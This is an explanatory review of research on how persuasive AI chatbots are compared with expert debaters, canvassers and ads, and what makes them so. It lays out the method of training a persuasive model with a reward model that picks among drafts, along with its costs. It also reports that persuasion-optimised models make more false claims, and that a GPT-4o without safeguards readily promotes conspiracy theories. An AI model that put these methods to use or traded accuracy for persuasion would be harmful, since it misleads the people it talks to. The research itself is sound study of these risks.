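Group averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, but they are hard to identify because each debater in the first study held only about 18 conversations. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the bus fare example, each debater's average has a standard error of nearly five points. Chance alone could make a mediocre debater match the AI or a gifted one appear ineffective.

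Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with this by using a statistical model that pulls each person's estimate towards the average of their class, more strongly when there is less evidence about that person. In this model, the best individual, a coached debater, was estimated at 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The researchers also repeated the analysis without this adjustment. Of 318 estimates, covering 275 people, three were significantly above the AI's by the usual one-sided test. If every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 estimates would have been significantly above it by chance.

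It's therefore unlikely that anyone in the contest was really better than the AI. People more persuasive than the AI may exist elsewhere, but skill seems to vary so little within each class that they would have to be very rare or very unlike these competitors.

The AI was ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among targets who began fairly opposed to the policy (at the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 among those who began fairly supportive (at the 75th), probably in part because supporters have less room to move. The lead was also smaller among targets who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

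### Coaching the debaters

Strong chess and Go programs have helped human players improve, so the debaters might have learned from the AI too. Before the second study, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and reread their own conversations. For each conversation, they could see for the first time how far they had moved the target, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

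They learned from this and wrote more. Their messages grew by 19%, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. That was an increase of only 1.6 claims, from about three to between four and five, while the AI made about 37.

The debaters' effect on attitudes rose by 1.0 point with coaching, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may not have helped. The gap between the debaters and the AI was 6.0 points in the first study and 4.1 in the second, comparing each group of debaters with the AI in its own study. The table shows a lead of 4.6 because that analysis pools the AI's results over three studies. Eight hours of coaching is little time to change habits built up over years of competition, but it is generous by the standards of most workplaces, and most of the gap remained.

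### Slowing the AI down

An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied almost at once with 294 words. Over six exchanges, the debater would write roughly 320 words and the AI 1,760. The second study included a version of the AI without this advantage in throughput, the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time. Software held back each of its replies for about 92 seconds, and the prompt asked for replies of about 51 words.

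The models were bad at keeping to the length, so the researchers reset the target each day to correct for earlier misses. With $E$ as the length they wanted on average, $\bar{M}_t$ as the average so far and $p_t$ as the share of conversations already collected, the next day's target was

$$\ell_t = \frac{E - p_t \bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}.$$

If the replies had averaged 60 words at the halfway point, the prompt would then specify 42-word replies to bring the overall average back to 51.

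The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the same models at full speed, a loss of nearly all their lead over the coached debaters. Because the software randomly assigned targets to the fast or slow version, the restrictions must have caused the loss. The experiment can't separate the effect of shorter replies, which give the target less to think about, from the effect of waiting a minute and a half for each one, which may be tedious.

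The targets' ratings of their partners offer limited evidence that the restrictions made the AI less persuasive mainly by removing information. When the AI was slowed down, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much the target had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well the target felt understood and how enjoyable the chat was fell by only about half as much, and the slowed AI seemed more human.

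### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI wins because it makes more checkable factual claims in a conversation. Software counted the factual claims in each conversation, a measure known as claim density, and then checked them by searching the web. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. That figure describes group averages, and single conversations are much less predictable.

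The researchers also adjusted the AI's advantage for the number of claims, using a logarithmic scale on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. When they excluded the slowed AI, the remaining advantage was 0.9 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 3.0, so the number of claims could account for all of the AI's advantage.

The slowed AI fits this explanation less well. It made about 12 claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, but only tied with them. When the researchers included it, the estimate reversed, putting humans 1.4 points ahead of an AI that made the same number of claims (the interval ran from −0.1 to 3.0). The debaters' facts may each have been more persuasive because they chose them better or tied them to something the target had said. Nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make more or fewer claims, so the apparent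 effect of making more claims could also come from other features of long answers, such as addressing every part of an objection.

The targets could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Accuracy varied widely between models. In the first version of the analysis, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Anthropic had seen a hint of the same problem in 2024, when the prompt that allowed its models to make up facts and sources was the most persuasive of the four.

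Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes a commentary by Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, who argues that if facts are what persuades people, this is good news about human reasonableness. He has a point, because a population that responds to evidence is better off than one that responds to flattery. But the people in the contest were responding to what looked like evidence, and with some models a good deal of it was wrong, so whether they ended up better informed depended on which model they got.

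### Raising money for Save the Children

Because canvassers are not paid to change attitudes, the fourth study had 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK compete with the AI to raise money for Save the Children. The firm's team had worked for the charity from 2016 to 2023, raising £824,297 from 22,583 donors, about £36.50 each. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Conversations lasted a median of ten minutes, and targets then decided how much of their £1 bonus to give.

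According to the revised version of the paper, the AI raised donations by 21.3 points over the control group, or about 21p a person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. In the June version, the effects were 17.2 and 6.4 points, and accounts from that time, such as Clark's in *Import AI 462*, give the smaller gap of 10.8 points. In the June analysis, the AI's lead came partly from persuading more people to give and partly from larger gifts by those who gave.

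The donations address the objection that people may move a slider on an attitude question to be polite, because giving away money costs something. The cost was small, though. The researchers had only just provided the pound, and giving up 21p of it is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly payment. The canvassers were also doing an unfamiliar version of their job. They couldn't make eye contact with donors, and the most they could raise from anyone was less than a thirtieth of what their team's donors had given on average.

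Targets rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven fundraising methods that the researchers asked about, including the six that its instructions didn't mention. Its largest lead was on helping people plan how and when they would give. Targets also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings call for caution, because people who enjoy a conversation may rate everything about it higher. Still, they don't suggest that the AI won only by reciting statistics. The donation study had no slowed version of the AI, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from throughput.

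### Months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the targets to answer the same questions again. A median of ten months had passed since the conversations in the first two studies, and about five months since those in the canvasser study. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effects had also shrunk substantially. Targets from the donation study received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on what they donated.

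The researchers had not preregistered this survey, and the people who responded may differ from those who did not. But a fall of about 85% is too large to attribute to details of the analysis. The comparison with humans therefore also depends on when researchers measure the outcome. The lead of four to eight points applies to the minutes after a conversation. That advantage is most useful to someone who needs an immediate decision, such as a fundraiser, or a campaigner on the eve of a vote.

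### Does speed count as skill?

If superhuman persuasion means having a larger effect than the best humans tested, the AI qualifies in typed conversations between strangers, where the outcome measured is attitudes or small donations. Some people will feel that this win shouldn't fully count, because if the AI only ties with good debaters when both write at the same pace, its advantage may come from typing faster rather than arguing better.

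One reply is that speed has always been part of what makes machines superhuman. A chess program's wins count even though much of its strength comes from the number of positions it can examine in a second. Similarly, people don't discount a persuasive message because it was written quickly. Producing 294 useful words in a moment also takes more than fast typing, because the AI has to understand an objection, find relevant facts and put them in a sensible order. The coached debaters had watched the AI do this and knew that it worked, but they still managed only one or two more claims per conversation.

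The slowed AI had about the same effect as the coached debaters (9.7 points), roughly twice that of random laypeople. The models seem to argue about as well as elite debaters at human speed, and better than any human in the contest at their own speed.

The opposing case is stronger on the rules of the contest. To keep AI-written text out of the human messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The debaters had done up to 16 hours of research but could use it only by retyping it from memory or notes while the target waited. A real campaign would give its staff prepared answers, and it might have several people share one account or let them send AI-drafted text. Anthropic pointed out in 2024 that nobody in its study had combined human editing with AI writing. The expert contest didn't test that combination either, since the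 debaters could study the AI's suggestions beforehand but not use them live. Some of the AI's lead may therefore come from the chat restrictions. How much is unknown, because prepared text helps only when it answers what the target has just said.

Some evidence suggests that a model can also win without producing more text than its opponent. In the debates of Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more than it did. It was still more persuasive than they were when it had a few personal details about them. Those opponents were ordinary people defending assigned positions, so the result doesn't show that a model writing so briefly could beat a champion debater.

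A spoken contest would be a good test of the throughput explanation. The debaters typed at about 34 words a minute, but people commonly speak at around 150. The AI couldn't gain much from its greater speed in speech, because nobody can follow a voice at several times the normal rate. If the AI's lead comes from throughput, most of it should disappear in a phone call, unless the AI can pack far more into each sentence or has other advantages. Rapport and standing might then favour the human.

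## What makes a language model persuasive

In the expert contest, persuaders who made more factual claims were more persuasive, but nobody had randomly assigned them to make more claims. The *Levers* experiments, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, can better separate causes. For each participant, software randomly chose which model did the persuading, which strategy its prompt told it to use, whether it received personal details about the participant, and whether it had help from extra training in persuasion.

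The three experiments took place in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025 and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. They had 76,977 participants in total, but only 42,357 different people, because some joined more than one experiment. GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims from about 91,000 conversations, and a version of it with web search scored their accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, these scores correlated at 0.84 with the ratings of two professional fact-checkers. The scores are therefore reliable enough to compare groups, but not to settle whether a particular claim is true.

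| Change | Gain in points | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 | Messages by the same models (6.1 to 6.9) |
| Newer post-training by the developer | 3.5 | GPT-4o as of August 2024 |
| Reward model, with open models | 2.3 | The same models without it (7.3) |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Prompt to be as persuasive as possible (8.3) |
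| Ten times more computation in training | 1.6 | The largest models at the time (10.6) |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.6 | The same models without it (9.8) |
| Personal details about the target | 0.4 | No personal details (8.5) |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | 0.3 (may be zero) | The same open models without it |

The gains come from different models and experiments, so they can't simply be added up. To estimate the combined effect, the researchers used a statistical program to pick the 500 conversations with settings predicted to be most persuasive. Those conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2.

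### Model size

Larger models are better at most tasks, so many people expected them to be better at persuasion too. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested this with single messages in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*. They had 24 models write 720 short messages on American political issues, and ran an experiment with 25,982 participants to see how far the messages moved people. If one model has $N_1$ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and another has $N_2$, the expected difference in their effects was

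$$1.26 \times \ln\frac{N_2}{N_1} \text{ points.}$$

Doubling a model's size makes it about 0.9 points more persuasive, whether it grows from one billion parameters to two or from 200 billion to 400 billion, which is far more expensive. One model with seven billion parameters was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, the leading models at the time.

The small models' main problem was that they sometimes failed to follow the prompt. The researchers scored each model on whether it wrote coherently, kept to the issue and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for this score, the advantage of size shrank towards zero. The leading models already had perfect scores, which suggested that even larger ones would gain little. The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), is more cautious.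 It drops "scaling law" from the title and calls failure to follow the prompt a potential explanation for the small models' disadvantage.

Size still mattered in the *Levers* experiments, which tested persuasion in conversation. Among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way for ordinary chat, ten times more computation added 1.8 points. Among commercial models, which each developer had post-trained in its own way, the estimate was only 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, both thought to be much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the March 2025 version, moved people by 8.6 points.

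In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), at Yale, tested newer models in two experiments with 19,145 participants, covering the American minimum wage and college tuition rates for illegal immigrants. On tuition, talking to a chatbot raised the share of people supporting the policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a campaign video of under a minute raised it by 13.5. An earlier study of Claude 3.5 in a similar setting had found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive.

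That may be right, but their two experiments don't show a clear jump from one model generation to the next. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 15.9 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16.7 in November. GPT improved by 2.8 points between versions, and Gemini fell slightly. Grok 4, which was in both experiments, fell by two points, so changes in the design (the chatbots argued for only one side in August) could account for differences of this size. The ranking of developers was steadier, with Claude the most persuasive and Grok generally the least. A Claude model, Opus 4.6, was also the most consistent performer in Hackenburg and colleagues' expert contest.

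### Training a model to persuade

One way to train a persuasive model is to have it imitate conversations that worked. In the *Levers* experiments, the researchers gave two open Llama models about 9,000 unusually persuasive conversations to learn from, and this made no detectable difference. Selecting the model's replies with a reward model worked much better. The procedure was as follows:

1. Take a finished conversation for which the target's change of opinion is known. Cut it off after the first exchange, then after the second, and so on, so that one conversation provides several training examples.
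2. Train a model to read each partial conversation and predict how persuaded the target will be at the end. The researchers used a copy of GPT-4o, and also had it predict the target's next reply and their ratings of the conversation, which discouraged it from memorising accidental details.
3. In a new conversation, use these predictions at every turn to choose among the chatbot's 12 or 20 drafts.

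Suppose the target says free bus travel is no use to people in villages. One draft might repeat that buses are good for the climate, a second might concede the point, and a third might describe a village where free travel saved the bus route. If the reward model predicts final ratings of 51, 48 and 57 respectively, the target sees only the third draft, which the chatbot might have produced once in twenty attempts.

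A simple model shows when this helps. Suppose the drafts differ in how persuasive they really are, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reward model's scores correlate with the truth at $\rho$. Choosing the best-scoring of $k$ drafts then beats sending a random one by

$$\rho \, \sigma \, m_k \text{ on average,}$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws, about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. Writing more drafts soon stops paying off. What matters more is whether the reward model is a good judge and whether the drafts vary enough for its judgement to matter.

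The reward model added 2.3 points to the Llama models and only 0.6 to the commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial post-training makes a model's replies more consistent, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. This probably explains much of the difference between open and commercial models. They report that the smallest Llama, with eight billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, level with or ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

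The smaller Llama can run on a laptop, but the reward model that judged its drafts was a version of GPT-4o running on OpenAI's servers. The smaller Llama also matched only the older GPT-4o, not the March 2025 version that scored almost 12. Someone who wanted to avoid commercial providers altogether would need an open reward model as well. That could plausibly work, but the experiments didn't test one.

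Imitation may work under other conditions. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an open model of the same size on persuasive arguments and found that its texts then moved readers 0.3 standard deviations further. Further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added nothing. However, they had first trained the model on conspiracy websites, partly to stop it refusing requests, so the gain may mostly have come from repairing damage that this earlier training did to its writing. The study also split its 835 participants across five groups, and it found GPT-4 no more persuasive than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with most other experiments.

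The 3.5-point gain between versions of GPT-4o is larger than the gain from either of these methods. It is also the hardest to explain, because OpenAI doesn't disclose enough about its post-training for outsiders to work out which change caused it.

### Telling the model how to argue

Every chatbot in the *Levers* experiments was told to persuade, and most were also given a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the target's moral values, or pointing out how many people already agreed. In deep canvassing, a method from doorstep campaigning, the chatbot drew out the target's views before arguing. Telling the chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction.

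The experiment compared the strategies only as these models carried them out, so they may still work well when people use them. An AI has no friends, so its story about a friend's illness is less moving, and listeners may doubt that its sympathy is real.

Chen and colleagues gave the same information prompt to newer models and found no overall benefit. The table gives their results from November 2025, as the rise in the percentage of people who took the chatbot's side:

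| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

GPT-5 lost almost half its effect with the information prompt, and GPT-4.1 had also done worse with it in August, by 4.4 points. The evidence that the prompt helps Claude and Grok is weaker, because each gained less than one point in August, with a margin of error of about three points. The safer conclusion is that the prompt hurts OpenAI's newer models and does little harm to the others.

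To find out why, Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive tactics. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to suggest something the target could do, such as calling a state representative, and conversations with more of this showed larger changes of opinion. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers did not show larger changes. The information prompt may therefore have made GPT-5 stop using a tactic that worked. But the change of opinion might instead cause the suggestion, if a chatbot waits until someone is starting to agree before suggesting that they call their representative.

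The conflict with the *Levers* results may also be smaller than it looks. The British experiments covered hundreds of issues, and participants probably knew little about many of them. Americans have heard about the minimum wage for years, so they may learn nothing new from another statistic. Newer models might also supply plenty of facts without being asked. In November, the chatbots typically wrote 757 words per conversation, while their targets wrote 68. A prompt that worked on GPT-4o in early 2025 may not work on its successors, so anyone who wants the most persuasive version of a new model has to test it.

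### Conversation or a single message

In the *Levers* experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message by the same model. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They had GPT-4 argue with about 3,700 Americans over immigration or schools, either in one message or in a six-turn conversation. Most versions moved people by 2.5 to 4 points, and conversations were no more persuasive than a generic message.

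The length of the conversations could explain the disagreement. Conversations in the study by Argyle and colleagues lasted a few minutes at most, while those in the *Levers* experiments averaged nine minutes. A longer conversation gives the chatbot time to answer objections, and also to say more. Argyle and colleagues also tried motivational interviewing, in which the chatbot asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change, without giving arguments or new information, and this was the weakest of their methods. So conversations may persuade mainly because of the arguments and information the chatbot gives. The *Levers* comparison can't confirm this, since nobody read a single message as long as a whole conversation.

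### The number of claims

Several of these results are related to the number of claims the model made. Across the eight prompts in the *Levers* experiments, those that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, and each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. The researchers estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the differences in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

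This leaves much unexplained, especially the reward model's effect. It raised the number of claims in the Llama models' conversations by only 1.15. At 0.3 points per claim, that should have added about a third of a point, but the gain was 2.3 points. The reward model must mostly have been selecting replies for some other quality. Perhaps they contained better facts or responded more directly to what the target had said.

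Even where claims matter, it isn't clear why. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits the target. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items. In the expert contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, so length alone probably doesn't explain the effect. The models also used fewer emphatic words than the humans, so they didn't win by sounding more certain.

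In the expert contest, the total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This suggests that people weren't weighing each claim carefully, since true claims should then have counted for more than false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no relation to whether targets thought their partner was making things up (a correlation of 0.05).

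### Persuasion and accuracy

Most of what the models in the *Levers* experiments said was true, with 81% of claims scoring above 50 for accuracy. But the changes that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate too:

- The information prompt cut the share of accurate claims by the newer GPT-4o from 78% to 62%.
- The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.
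- The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

Imitating persuasive conversations did the opposite. It raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasion about the same.

In the 500 conversations with the most persuasive settings, the chatbots made 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of them were inaccurate. In the average conversation, they made 5.6 claims, and 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive settings therefore produced roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with roughly one in the average conversation.

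The false claims are more likely a by-product than the cause of the extra persuasion. A model that has to keep producing facts probably starts with its most reliable ones and then moves on to less reliable ones. The researchers found that conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would persuade better, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test of lying because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In Anthropic's 2024 study, by contrast, the prompt that allowed invented facts was the most persuasive.

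If falsehood is a by-product of optimising for persuasion, the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy needn't be permanent. Some models in the expert contest were more accurate than the human persuaders and also changed people's views much more. But a developer who optimises for persuasion has little reason to prevent errors that the audience doesn't notice, so they would have to reward accuracy separately.

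### How much personal details help

Much of the public worry about AI persuasion concerns microtargeting, which means tailoring each message to the recipient's traits. In the *Levers* experiments, using personal details increased persuasion by 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method of using them added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from targeted messages over generic ones, in a study that could have detected a difference of about two points.

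Other researchers have found larger benefits from personalisation. Dalmiere and colleagues describe four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which personalised messages about topics such as exercise and charity influenced people more than generic ones. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) summarises work by Simchon and colleagues in which political advertisements written to suit the reader's personality also did better, but the effects on individuals were small. In the debates studied by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 clearly beat its human opponents only when it had personal details about them.

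These results conflict less than they seem to, because knowing about someone helps a persuader only if the best argument for that person differs from the best argument for everyone else. Suppose an argument about household costs moves bus users by 10 points and drivers by 8, while one about clean air moves them by 7 and 6. The cost argument works better on both groups, so knowing who drives doesn't help. Most political arguments seem to follow this pattern. People may differ more in what gets them to exercise or give to charity.

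The chatbot also learns about the target during the conversation, even if it was told nothing beforehand. Someone who objects to free bus travel because of their taxes will usually say so, and the chatbot can answer that objection. The *Levers* experiments therefore measured how much a file of personal details adds to a conversation that is already partly personalized.

What the models are told about each participant also matters. In the first experiment, they received the participant's rating of the policy and written reasons for it. Later experiments added age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, how confident participants felt and how much they cared about the issue. A campaign could buy or guess most of this. None of the experiments gave the models years of a participant's messages, a record of what had persuaded them before, or traits inferred from their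 behaviour, and participants didn't return to a chatbot that remembered them. Argyle and colleagues say that background information that is harder to get might work better than the details they used, and that the effect of repeated or longer contact is unknown. Hölbling and colleagues found that only one study in their review had explicitly personalised its messages.

Researchers are beginning to test other kinds of data. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) examines a chatbot that adapts to physiological signals without telling the user. It also describes charity experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave. A companion chatbot with detailed information about its user may therefore be better liked without being much more persuasive. The evidence so far gives little reason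 to fear a model that has been given a user's age and party, but there is almost no evidence about a model that someone has talked to every day for a year.

### Who could build a persuasive model

The cheapest method is to prompt a commercial model, which takes no training and hardly any money. The models rarely refuse. In the Yale experiments, a chatbot refused in only one conversation, when Claude discussed both sides instead of arguing the one it was assigned. Those experiments used mainstream policy questions, and developers may block more extreme requests.

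A group that wants to avoid a developer's rules can use an open model. In 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues trained one on 10,000 examples from a public dataset and found it as persuasive as the version Meta had extensively post-trained itself. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that fine-tuning, a form of further training, can make even tiny models that anyone can get as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. The results support this only if "fine-tuning" includes adding the reward model, since imitation alone didn't help.

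Most of the cost of a reward model is in collecting its training data. The researchers used 56,283 conversations with opinions measured before and after. If each took 15 minutes and participants earned £12 an hour, paying them would cost about £170,000, before fees and computing. Running the system is also more expensive than ordinary chat, because it writes 12 or 20 replies for every one it sends. A national campaign, a large company or a government could easily afford this, but a lone activist probably couldn't. A smaller dataset might be enough, though the experiments didn't test how small it could be.

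The conversation logs are not public because they contain participants' private opinions. Anyone starting from scratch would have to collect new conversations, but a company that already records what people do after reading its messages could train on those records.

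## How long the effects last and how far they reach

A persuasive chatbot can change an election or a charity's income only if people talk to it and still hold their new opinion when they vote or give. Paid experiments guarantee the conversation and usually measure opinions within minutes of it. The value of a ten-point effect outside these experiments therefore depends on how fast it fades and how much it costs to get people to talk to the chatbot. It also depends on the subject, since participants in the *Levers* experiments had probably never argued about many of the policies before.

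### Opinions about real candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that tried to change voters' existing views of candidates for national office during real campaigns. In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They also picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained in writing why. A chatbot that ran on GPT-4o and could search the web received these answers, then argued for one of the candidates over three rounds lasting about eight minutes. The researchers ran similar experiments before the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, and on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs.

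The election experiments had no neutral control group. They compared people who talked to a chatbot supporting one side with people who talked to a chatbot supporting the other. The difference between the groups is the sum of the two chatbots' effects, so the average effect of a single chatbot is half that difference.

| Vote | People | Gap in preference (points) | Gap in stated vote (percentage points) |
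|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.2 to 3.1 |
| Canadian parliament | 766 | 10.0 | 8.4 to 9.8 |
| Polish president | 523 | 9.9 | 6.3 to 9.5 |
| Massachusetts drug question | 193 | 22.7 | – |

The Canadian and Polish rows cover the standard version of the chatbot, and the Massachusetts row covers people who had no strong view beforehand.

The gap was smallest for the best-known candidates. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the published reviewers' reports on the study, a referee remarked that many people assume opinions of Trump hardly ever change. A candidate's opponents moved more than their supporters. Polskie Radio reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 2.3 points and the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9, about four times the effect of video adverts in earlier American elections.

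Another referee objected that someone who goes from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. The answers about voting are more informative. Out of every hundred Americans, about three more said they would vote for Harris after talking to the chatbot supporting her than after talking to the one supporting Trump. Talking to their own candidate's chatbot also raised supporters' estimates of how likely they were to vote by about two points, and by four to five points among those who weren't already certain to vote. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice below one percentage point. But that figure comes from real campaigns, while the chatbot figures are based on intentions people stated straight after a conversation.

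The Canadian and Polish experiments also give better evidence about the effect of facts than the counts of claims in earlier studies, because some participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot instructed to avoid facts and evidence. That instruction cut the gap in preference from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland.

Some of these factual claims were wrong, more often when the chatbot supported a right-wing candidate. On a scale from 0 to 100, the pro-Trump chatbot's statements scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy than the pro-Harris chatbot's. The gap was about five points in Canada and six in Poland. Lin and colleagues gave the American participants' opening answers to twelve other models and found the same pattern in all of them. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models have a larger store of accurate, useful information for one side than for the other.

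The scoring could explain part of the difference. The AI model that did the fact-checking gave some passages zero mainly because they were subjective praise. However, it did this to praise of Harris's integrity as well as Trump's. When the researchers showed 80 of its verdicts to a mixed group of Democrats and Republicans, the group on average agreed with every one.

### What remains weeks later

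More than a month after the American conversations, 84% of the participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues compared each person's change at that point with their change right after the conversation, and report that slightly more than a third of the effect remained. For every 10 points participants had moved at first, they were still, on average, about 3.4 points from where they started.

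This method doesn't compare the randomly assigned groups. If someone was already drifting towards Harris for other reasons, the drift could show up in both later ratings and count as persistence. Lin and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, because the first two ratings were only minutes apart. Comparing the groups directly gives a similar but much less certain estimate, with 26% of the effect remaining. That is about three quarters of a point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

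The Yale group's earlier study is firmer evidence that some of the effect lasts. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, randomly assigned 5,198 Americans to chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college tuition for illegal immigrants, watch a three-minute video of a teacher on the same subject, or watch an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points immediately and by 0.21 five weeks later, so 57% of the effect remained. The chatbot's effect was no more lasting than that of the teacher's video, which fell from 0.35 to 0.20.

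In the expert contest, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. If the effect had faded at the rate measured in the tuition study, less than 1% would have been left by then. The two studies used different models, issues and countries, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts.

### Conspiracy beliefs

Beliefs about conspiracies seem to stay changed for longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 conspiracy believers about the evidence that had convinced each of them. Their belief in the theory fell by about a fifth, and the effect was still there two months later. One possible reason is that the believers had never heard an answer to their own evidence and heard little against the chatbot's answer afterwards,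 whereas voters in a campaign hear from the other side every day.

Chatbots can draw on decades of rebuttals to old conspiracy theories, but they can also reduce belief in new ones. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot on theories that were only days old, after the attempt to kill Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with an unrelated chat, the chatbot reduced belief by 7.0 points in the first case and 7.5 in the second. It also reduced belief by about six points more than a list of the known facts did. When almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking people what would change their minds.

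The follow-ups to these two experiments asked about new events. Two months after the first attack on Trump, police charged another man with attempting to assassinate him. People who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this second attempt would stay hidden from most people. The researchers had not preregistered that analysis. They did preregister the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, which asked 872 people about an attack on a Michigan church. The earlier conversation made no detectable difference to their answers (−0.5 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 2.4). Their belief in conspiracies in general was 3.3 points lower, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Several of these researchers also worked on the election study, and they call results from that study's method of measuring persistence "merely suggestive".

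Chatbots can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories about as well as they weaken it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Ordinary GPT-4o was almost as effective at promoting the theories and rarely refused. Large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory, with 16% of people moving by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

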